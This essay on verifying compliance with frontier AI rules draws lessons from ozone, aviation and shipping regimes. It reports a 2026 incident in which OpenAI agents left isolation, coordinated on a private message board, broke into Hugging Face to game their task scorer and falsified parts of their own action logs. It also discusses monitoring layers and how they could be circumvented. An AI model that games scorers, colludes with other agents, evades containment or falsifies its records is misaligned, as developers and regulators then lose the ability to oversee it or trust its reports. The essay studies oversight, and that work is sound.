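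Trade secrets are another obstacle. A developer's training methods may be worth billions, and spies have more chances to steal them when more governments hold them. Under *Recital 167* of the EU AI Act (European Commission), authorities should protect trade secrets, national security interests and classified information. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the Act doesn't properly distinguish publishing a secret from showing it to a regulator in confidence, although the risks are very different. Regulators could often avoid the problem by sharing a conclusion, such as that a model's safeguards failed a certain test, without the details that would help a rival or an attacker.

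Security findings are harder to share. If the British institute discovers how to make a model write working cyberattacks, its partners need to know, but each person it tells could leak the technique before the developer has fixed the model. A government may also want to keep the technique secret so that its own spies can use it. The Canadian institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their aims and methods but withhold details that people could misuse (AISI).

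The regulators' legal powers also differ. The AI Office can fine a developer, while the British institute tests models by agreement. The institute could not force a developer to hand over records for the AI Office, whereas a securities regulator could do so for a foreign counterpart under the 2002 memorandum. If the institute passed its findings to the AI Office and a fine followed, developers might stop giving the institute models. A British–EU agreement would therefore have to specify whether the AI Office could use such findings as evidence or only as a reason to run its own tests. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two bodies' mandates overlap, and considers where they should collaborate, coordinate, only communicate or stay separate.

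California and the AI Office are already both pursuing OpenAI over its break-in at Hugging Face. Neither has announced an arrangement to share evidence. California's lawsuit may produce internal documents that the AI Office would struggle to get, but it isn't clear that a US state could sign the kind of confidentiality arrangement the AI Act provides for.

American courts offer a possible way around this. A federal statute lets them order a company to produce evidence for use in a foreign proceeding, and in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court held that this can include an investigation by the European Commission. AMD had complained to the Commission about Intel and wanted Intel's documents to support its case. The AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, so one of them could likewise ask an American court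 for the provider's documents. It would probably need the Commission's support. In AMD's case the Commission said it didn't want the documents, and the trial court refused to order Intel to produce them.

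## How could an outsider tell whether a developer is complying?

Before California regulators can share evidence with Brussels for a case against OpenAI, someone has to find out what OpenAI did. How hard that is depends on the rule.

### What an outsider can check

Chips are the easiest thing for an outsider to count. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and they need buildings, power and cooling. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second and in practice runs at perhaps 40% of that speed during training. A site with 10,000 H100s would need around 290 days to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in California's definition of a frontier developer, and a site with 100,000 would need 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can therefore calculate the most computation the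 developer could have used for training there, without seeing any code.

Other rules need other evidence:

| Rule | Useful evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Register large computing sites or limit training runs | Chip counts, power use, records of what the chips ran | Whether the model is dangerous |
| Test models for dangerous abilities before release | The developer's results, outside tests of the same model | Whether the tests were good enough |
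| Protect models against theft | Inspections, trial break-ins | Whether a better attacker would succeed |
| Follow a safety plan and report incidents | Internal records, interviews, staff who come forward | Anything that nobody noticed or wrote down |

Outside tests of a model don't show how its developer will use it. On 26 June 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had used the model over the internet and could read the model's raw reasoning, under an agreement that required OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff to approve the text of the assessment. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI was running the same model in the experiments that led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

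Evaluators don't need such an agreement to test open-weight models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025, all done without the companies' involvement. An American evaluator can therefore check some of a Chinese developer's products. But the evaluator sees only what the developer chose to release, and learns nothing about the tests the developer ran before release or how it guards its unreleased models.

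### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments that distrust each other could check compliance with a rule on large-scale AI development. Inspectors would have to confirm that a developer's declared work is what the developer says it is and complies with the rule. They would also have to confirm that the developer has no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper describes six kinds of monitoring, or "layers", each of which could in principle be enough for both checks on its own.

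**Security features in chips.** Many chips can already block unapproved software at startup, or seal off data while processing it. Baker and colleagues suggest building on these features so that chips log traces of their activity, which inspectors could analyse without seeing the developer's secrets. This method could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But a government would have to trust chips that a rival country's companies may have designed or made, and developers might have to replace their existing chips.

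The chips in a training run constantly exchange data. A network tap that both sides had vetted could intercept this traffic and compare it with the declared work. Developers could add some versions to existing chips, but the strongest need redesigned hardware. Researchers still have to work out how to use the traffic to confirm that a cluster did only what its owner declared.

**Analog sensors**, such as power meters, could help estimate how much computing a data centre did in total. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work on a small set of computers that both sides guard, then check whether the declared work accounts for the total. Developers could fit the sensors to existing sites, but somebody would have to build the guarded computers, and methods for comparing power use with particular AI work need more research.

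**Whistleblower programmes** would give staff a private way to report a violation and a reason to use it. They need no new technology, so governments could set them up soon. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. This method is simple and has precedents, but its success depends on how well staff can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them.

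National intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other country's consent. But third parties have trouble checking that evidence, and an agency protecting its sources may be unable to show company A any of it.

Baker and colleagues want several layers at once because the layers have different weaknesses. If each caught half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, two would catch three quarters and all six would miss fewer than 2%. Real layers would probably share some weaknesses, so that figure is optimistic. Baker and colleagues also expect that the three hardware layers can be circumvented until research advances substantially, which for now leaves the three that depend on people.

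A rule can make inspection easier by treating refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as the AI Act does when a provider withholds information. Monitoring can leak secrets or give too much power to whoever runs it. Baker and colleagues would limit it to large computing sites. Where the monitoring equipment is also used for enforcement, they would require several parties to approve any penalty.

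### Inspectors now or better chips later

Governments can make up for missing technology by letting inspectors in. According to Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. A less intrusive option is to verify chips' rough locations remotely, by timing how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but that probably requires more secure chips. Either way, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow.

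According to a November 2024 review, the vast majority of the methods it covered needed years of research and development. One of the quicker ones was a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its work. By the review's estimate, a version could be ready in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. No international agreement relies on such a device yet.

They also liked the idea of restricting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips. The chips could still answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but no access to the developer's code. Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective, and are more confident in them than Baker and colleagues are.

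Their optimism depends on the assumptions that governments badly want an agreement and that the size of a training run is some indication of danger. They accept that future rules may have to cover later stages of training or the everyday use of models.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

A power meter at OpenAI in July 2026 would have correctly shown chips running a cybersecurity test, but it would not have shown how the models misbehaved during the test. When Brando Benifei complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post, he was objecting that outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to find out what its models had done and then to admit it.

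OpenAI invited outside investigators to its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days there. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI asked them back twice, the second time to give them fuller data after they pointed out gaps. They obtained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

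OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they found a way to communicate on a message board of their own, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a general way to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

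The investigators also found that agents had been researching how to falsify records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small in scale. Auditors of frontier developers therefore can't assume the logs are accurate, even if every employee is honest.

The investigation was limited in several ways. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not review how OpenAI handled the affair or what it planned to change. They had so much data that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it let the investigators publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report.

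METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because they wouldn't need an invitation.

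According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to have more access, so that they can run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found incidents there too, and stopped all such tests the day it saw signs that models might have reached the internet. A regulator that fined every company for admitting to incidents could easily discourage such disclosures and reviews.

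### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators would make this sort of access permanent. Amodei wants them to check whether a developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He cites bank supervision as a precedent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, has long stationed examiners inside the largest ones. The examiners have a legal right to see the banks' records, and the agency can restrict the banks' business.

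Supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from its supervisors when it collapsed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve later concluded that the supervisors had not pushed hard enough for solutions.

Anthropic announced its own arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have desks and company computers at Anthropic, with access similar to that of its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to redact certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. By 15 December it aims to propose how governments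 could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them.

These terms are better than those for the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers had only an internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was the first assessment with deeper access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic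 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that Risk Report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, its central estimate was a factor just below 2. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but its safety policy treats a doubling in the speed of AI progress as a warning sign, so readers would have wanted to know how close it was, which only someone with the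 private version could have told them.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they provide less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

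Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff are too close to people at the companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its refusal of payment addresses the usual worry that auditors want the next contract, but not these objections. Until a law gives evaluators a right to stay, comparing them to bank examiners overstates their authority.

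In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) suggests that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" may be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make precise claims for evaluators to test. This would help, but a developer could still choose claims that are easy to prove. If a rule is vague, even a good evaluator can't determine precisely whether a developer is complying with it.

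### Staff who speak up

Employees may know about problems that evaluators don't think to ask about. California's SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who manage the most serious risks. Their employers may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In the EU, people can report breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office through an online tool.

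Neither helps an engineer in Hangzhou much, so Baker and colleagues count protecting whistleblowers from their own governments among the problems a programme has to solve.

Companies have sometimes discouraged employees from speaking up. OpenAI once used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the condition in 2024 after journalists exposed it, and said it had never carried out the threat.

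On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

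Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had authorised. Developers need rules about secrets even when evaluators are on site, but employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably tell it less. SB 53 may not resolve that uncertainty, because its list of protected recipients doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR. Developers could avoid some of these disputes by agreeing in writing what staff may discuss with evaluators, and lawmakers could add approved evaluators to the list.

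### When is a warning sign enough to punish?

Every method of checking makes mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 developers break a rule, and a check catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the rule | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Kept the rule | 4.75 | 90.25 | 95 |
| Total | 8.75 | 91.25 | 100 |

The check produces 4 true alarms and about 5 false ones, so a flagged developer is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty. A regulator should therefore investigate flagged developers before fining any of them.

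If the inquiry is as accurate as the first check and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, it will confirm on average 3.2 of the 4 true alarms and about 0.24 false ones. A developer that fails both is about 93% likely to have broken the rule. However, the two stages together catch 64% of violators, down from 80% with the first check alone.

By the same arithmetic, adding layers also increases the chance of a false alarm. If six independent checks each flag 5% of compliant developers, more than a quarter of compliant developers will set off at least one. But there are few frontier developers, so a regulator could investigate every alarm.

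### What do rivals need to see?

In the assurance game between companies A and B, A runs its safety tests only if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will run its own. Say A starts 60% sure, then learns that B has passed the check in the example. A careful company passes 95% of the time and a careless one 20%, so A can now be 88% sure, and it runs its tests. But if the check catches only 20% of careless companies, a pass raises A's confidence to only 64%, so A doesn't run its tests.

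A therefore needs to know the result of the check, how reliable the check is, who did it, and what B kept from them. It doesn't need B's code, training methods, or the details of a dangerous ability.

Knowing how good a rival's models are may not help a developer. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a history of his company's "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. He proposed common limits, based partly on this measure, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code, so a limit on loss alone would miss improvements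 made there.

Figures like these can help developers agree on a speed limit and see who is near it. But they measure how capable a rival is rather than how careful it is, so they could also make close competitors rush.

Technology may eventually let rivals test each other's models without seeing inside them. Scher and Thiergart describe sealed areas on chips that run only software both sides have approved and prevent either side from reading the other's data. Existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a determined government.

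A simpler arrangement would be for one evaluator to apply the same test at both companies and publish the result. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is studying different questions at each, on different terms, so it can't yet tell either company that the other has met the same standard. It has no presence at DeepSeek.

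## How did ozone, aviation and shipping rules deal with outsiders and cheats?

No evaluator can enter DeepSeek's offices without its consent, but the US Coast Guard routinely boards Chinese ships in American ports. Rules for shipping, aviation and the chemical industry have all had to deal with companies whose own governments couldn't or wouldn't control them. They differ in who checks for violations, what happens to violators, and what happens to countries that stay out.

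### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the usual coolants in refrigerators, and manufacturers also used them in spray cans, insulating foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs were rising into the stratosphere and destroying ozone, which shields the Earth from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but the main European producers faced no such ban.

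This put DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC maker, in company A's position. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) gives an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20% of the world market by acting alone. Acting alone also left them with spare factories, which kept prices and profits low for years.

DuPont opposed further rules until 1986. By then British scientists had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the EPA was talking about an 85% cut in production. An environmental manager at DuPont and the head of the industry's lobby group both thought strict American rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. In September 1986 the lobby group, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, accepted international controls, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), an account by America's chief negotiator. DuPont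 announced its change of position immediately afterwards.

A treaty would bind DuPont's European rivals too. Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's support depended on whether American officials could assure it that the treaty would give those rivals no advantage. But DuPont also expected a treaty to be milder than American law. It wanted 20 to 30 years to replace CFCs, while the EPA wanted them replaced in ten. *Du Pont*, a hostile history by Greenpeace, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

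Some companies could also make money by selling substitutes for CFCs. These would cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still on sale. Only a handful of large companies could develop them, and DuPont had a head start because it had spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005).

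European producers suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough and wanted a law to create a market for it. Their governments supported them. Benedick's team once came across an official European Community negotiating instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC maker.

DuPont was therefore an incumbent seeking both assurance and an advantage. Its mixed motives don't make the treaty a bad one, but they suggest that a government can use a company's self-interest to get a rule adopted, as long as the company doesn't decide how strict the rule is.

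The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The treaty's members later turned the cut into a ban, from the end of 1995 for rich countries and from 2010 for developing ones.

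### Threats and payments to countries outside the treaty

CFC production could have moved to countries that hadn't signed the Montreal Protocol. The treaty's section on trade (UNEP, *Article 4*) therefore made members ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members from 1990, and exports to them from 1993. A later ban covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid the bans by proving that it kept to the same limits as members.

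South Korea was the most important country that the Montreal Protocol's trade bans helped to win over. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that the country was making 52% of the CFCs it used by 1990, up from 36% a year earlier, and could probably have become self-sufficient. But it had exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and its factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards. The treaty required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs as well as goods containing them. That threat helped persuade South Korea to join in 1992, a year before members dropped the idea because their experts had found that CFCs used to clean electronics left no detectable trace.

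India and China had less to fear from a trade ban. They had nearly 40% of the world's people, most of whom did not yet own a refrigerator, and they made clear they would join only if rich countries helped pay for substitutes. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. It began with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million to cover India and China. Developing countries also had ten more years to comply.

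The OECD considers the fund critical to bringing in India and China. Once they joined, the market outside the treaty was so small that almost every other country was better off inside. Every country has now joined.

By 2025 countries had pledged a total of $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that they approved another $695 million in November 2026. Experts had estimated the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

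In practice, members that break the treaty's rules mostly get help rather than punishment. A member can report another member or itself to a committee of ten countries, which makes recommendations to a meeting of all the members. UNEP's *Annex V* lists the possible responses: assistance, cautions, and suspension of treaty rights such as trade. When Russia missed its 1996 deadline, the other members recommended international funding for its phase-out, and Russia restricted its exports. UNEP records that in 2025 Israel reported itself for exceeding its limit on another group of ozone-depleting chemicals and began working on a plan to comply.

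This approach suits a government that is trying to comply but can't afford to. It does little about smugglers, who were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of banned chemicals a year in the 1990s. It also relies on governments to report their own figures, so any production that a factory hides from its government can go unreported under the treaty too.

### How scientists caught the CFC-11 cheats

According to official figures, production of CFC-11, a gas used mainly in insulating foam, had ended by 2010. Old foam still leaks the gas, which lasts about 50 years in the air, so its concentration should have fallen slowly and steadily. After 2012, scientists measuring it at remote stations around the world noticed that the decline was slowing.

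In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) calculated that CFC-11 emissions from 2014 to 2016 had been about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, above the 2002–2012 average, according to NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test of the Montreal Protocol*. Leaks from old foam were unlikely to explain so large a rise, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

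The measurements also gave clues about where the emissions came from. The gap between concentrations in the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. In Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also tended to be rich in other industrial gases from eastern Asia. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) then used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, which are close enough to pick up plumes from particular regions. It combined these readings with models of the wind and traced at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern mainland China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

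The stations couldn't identify a factory or even an industry. But the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that Chinese foam makers were still using CFC-11, and the Chinese authorities closed some illegal plants, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. China also promised stricter enforcement and better tracking of the chemical used to make CFC-11.

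Global CFC-11 emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimated that they dropped 26% in a single year, by 18,000 tonnes (give or take 6,000), to 52,000 tonnes in 2019. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the decline from the 2014–2017 average, give or take 30 percentage points. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) reported that the region's emissions had returned to their pre-2013 level of about 5,000 tonnes a year.

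The members did not suspend any of China's rights under the treaty. Exposure seems to have been enough to bring emissions down, but Chinese inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the measurements implied, so it isn't clear who stopped or why. The system was also slow. About five years passed between the start of the increase and its publication, and when emissions fell, scientists still hadn't found where the rest of the increase came from. Montzka and colleagues estimate that foam made in the meantime may have added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the CFC-11 that will eventually leak out.

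The treaty's members are trying to fill the gaps, and the Multilateral Fund has set aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects on regional monitoring. But the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, says in its *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) that there are legitimate questions about whether the treaty's institutions are fit for purpose.

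### Aviation grades the regulator

A country can't send its own inspectors to every foreign airline that wants to land there. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries therefore accept one another's aircraft certificates and pilot licences if these meet the minimum standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states.

ICAO has audited its member governments since 1999, leaving them to oversee the airlines. Its auditors check, for example, whether a country has adequate safety laws, enough trained inspectors and an independent way of investigating accidents. ICAO publishes each country's score and flags the most serious problems as "significant safety concerns". The average score across countries has been roughly 70% in recent years. ICAO can't ground planes, so it relies on other countries to penalize failures by restricting access to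 their airports.

Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet ICAO's standards. The program began two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. If an authority doesn't meet the standards, the FAA puts its country in Category 2. That country's airlines can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

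Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 until September 2023. During that time, American airlines could add flights to Mexico, but Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States. This restriction helps competitors in A's position, but it also gives the United States a motive to downgrade countries unfairly. The FAA judges countries by ICAO's standards instead of its own, which offers some protection against that.

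The EU bans airlines outright. In January 2004 a charter plane belonging to Flash Airlines, an Egyptian company, crashed into the Red Sea with 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline, but the passengers had no easy way of knowing. The EU has published a common list since 2006. After the update of June 2025 it contained 169 banned airlines:

- 142 airlines from 17 countries whose authorities the EU considered inadequate
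- 22 Russian airlines
- five airlines banned because of their own failings

The EU draws on ICAO's audits and on inspections of foreign planes at European airports to decide which airlines to ban. A country-wide ban can punish a careful airline for its government's weak regulation, though it also gives that airline a reason to lobby for better regulators. Twelve of the 17 countries under such bans were in Africa, and the African Airlines Association has complained that the EU's list damages confidence in the continent's airlines generally.

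Almost every country belongs to ICAO, so members that ignore its rules are a more common problem than outsiders. After Western sanctions in 2022, Russia put hundreds of foreign-owned leased aircraft on its own register without the owners' consent. ICAO flagged a significant safety concern and the FAA downgraded Russia's safety rating, but Russian airlines still fly at home and to countries that let them in.

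### Do downgrades make flying safer?

Safety flags, downgrades and airline bans do seem to make governments improve their oversight. ICAO flagged Thailand in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded it to Category 2 that December. Thailand created a new aviation regulator and made its international airlines qualify for their operating certificates again. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, but the FAA kept Thailand in Category 2 until April 2025. The EU banned every Indonesian airline in 2007. Indonesia's ICAO score rose from about 45% in 2014 to about 80% in 2017, and the EU lifted the last of the bans in June 2018.

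It is much harder to establish whether this prevents crashes, because fatal accidents are too rare for a few years of a country's record to show how well it supervises its airlines. In October 2018, four months after the EU lifted its last bans on Indonesian airlines, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta and killed 189 people. Investigators found faults in maintenance and in the crew's response, but also in the design of the plane's flight-control software.

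The FAA had approved that design, and other regulators had largely relied on its approval. When a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, China grounded the model the next day. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, after most of the world had acted, yet nobody had downgraded the United States. Aviation's system works best on countries that need access to larger markets, and it offers little protection when the leading regulator misjudges its own country's leading manufacturer.

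### Shipping inspects whatever arrives

A shipowner can choose which country to register a ship in, and that country is responsible for the ship's safety. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping tonnage, most of it owned by foreigners. Registries earn fees from owners, so a strict registry may lose business to a lax one, which is the kind of race to the bottom that A fears.

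In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, an American-owned tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Brittany and spilled about 220,000 tonnes of oil. In 1982, 14 European countries agreed in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding to inspect foreign ships in their ports and share the results. Similar agreements now cover most of the world's coasts.

A shared database rates each ship by its age, type, owner, flag and past inspections. A high-risk ship is due for inspection every five to six months and a low-risk ship only every two to three years, so good owners save time and money. Inspectors can detain a dangerous ship until its owner fixes it. After repeated detentions, the members can refuse the ship entry to all their ports. The first ban lasts at least three months, and the ban can eventually become permanent.

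Port states also rank flag states by how often inspectors detain their ships. Registering with a lax flag state can therefore cost a shipowner more in inspections than it saves in fees. A country also gains no advantage by refusing to sign the safety conventions, because inspectors give its ships "no more favourable treatment" than those of countries that signed.

The Paris members carry out about 17,000 inspections a year. Recently around 4% of these, or roughly 700, have led to a ship being detained, down from 9.5% in 2000. Ships have probably improved, but the members have also changed how they choose which ships to inspect, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable.

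Better evidence comes from following individual ships. Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff did this in *On the Effectiveness of Port State Control Inspections* (2008), using Swedish inspections from 1996 to 2001, and found that inspectors reported 63% fewer faults at a ship's next inspection. The true improvement may be smaller, because ships whose owners stopped sending them to Swedish ports would have dropped out of the data.

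Some shipowners do try to escape the rules. In a 2011 paper, Cariou and Wolff found that ships in poor condition were more likely to change their flag or the private society that certifies them. But the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre argued in *Flagging Standards* (2006) that the threat of exclusion had pushed many lax registries to raise their standards, and that standards had settled somewhere between the strictest and the laxest.

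Since 2022, hundreds of mostly old tankers, known as the shadow fleet, have made a business of avoiding the rules while carrying Russian oil to buyers such as India and China. Many pass through the Baltic without calling at an EU port, and international law gives coastal states only limited power to stop passing ships.

The *Eagle S*, registered in the Cook Islands, was one of these tankers. In December 2024 Finland brought it into Finnish waters on suspicion of dragging its anchor across a power cable to Estonia. Port inspectors found 32 faults and detained it, and Finland could make the owner repair them. But in October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the criminal case against the ship's officers over the cable, ruling that Finland had no jurisdiction because the damage had occurred outside its territorial waters.

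### How similar is AI?

Frontier AI has one clear advantage over these industries and several disadvantages.

| | CFCs | Airlines | Ships | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see violations? | Yes, in the air, but slowly | Partly, through audits and airport inspections | Mostly, once on board | Seldom, without the developer's help |
| How many producers or operators? | Fewer than 20 major producers | More than a thousand | Tens of thousands of ships | A few |
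| Is there a safer substitute? | Yes, and profitable for the big producers | Yes, better-run airlines | Yes, better-run ships | Less dangerous models, but usually less capable ones |
| Must it physically enter the market? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Having few developers makes AI rules easier to enforce, and the ozone treaty at first had the same advantage with CFC makers. Falkner counts 13 of them among the founders of the industry's joint programmes for testing substitutes, and 17 taking part by the mid-1990s. But the cheats of the 2010s were probably not among them. Foam makers in Shandong could buy CFC-11 from small illegal plants because the chemistry was old and well known. The same may happen with AI if training a dangerous model becomes cheap enough for companies that nobody is monitoring.

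The CFC-11 discovery has no good equivalent in AI. Scientists could measure the air over South Korea without China's permission, and Chinese factories couldn't stop their emissions from drifting there. A developer that skips a safety test releases nothing for outsiders to measure, and the finished model shows little of how its maker behaved. The treaty's members gave up on regulating circuit boards cleaned with CFCs for much the same reason, since the finished boards showed little of how they were made.

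Delay in catching cheats also matters more with AI. Five years of illegal CFC-11 production did limited damage to the ozone layer, because the harm builds up slowly and emissions fell once the cheating was discovered. AI can do harm faster, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a single set of tests.

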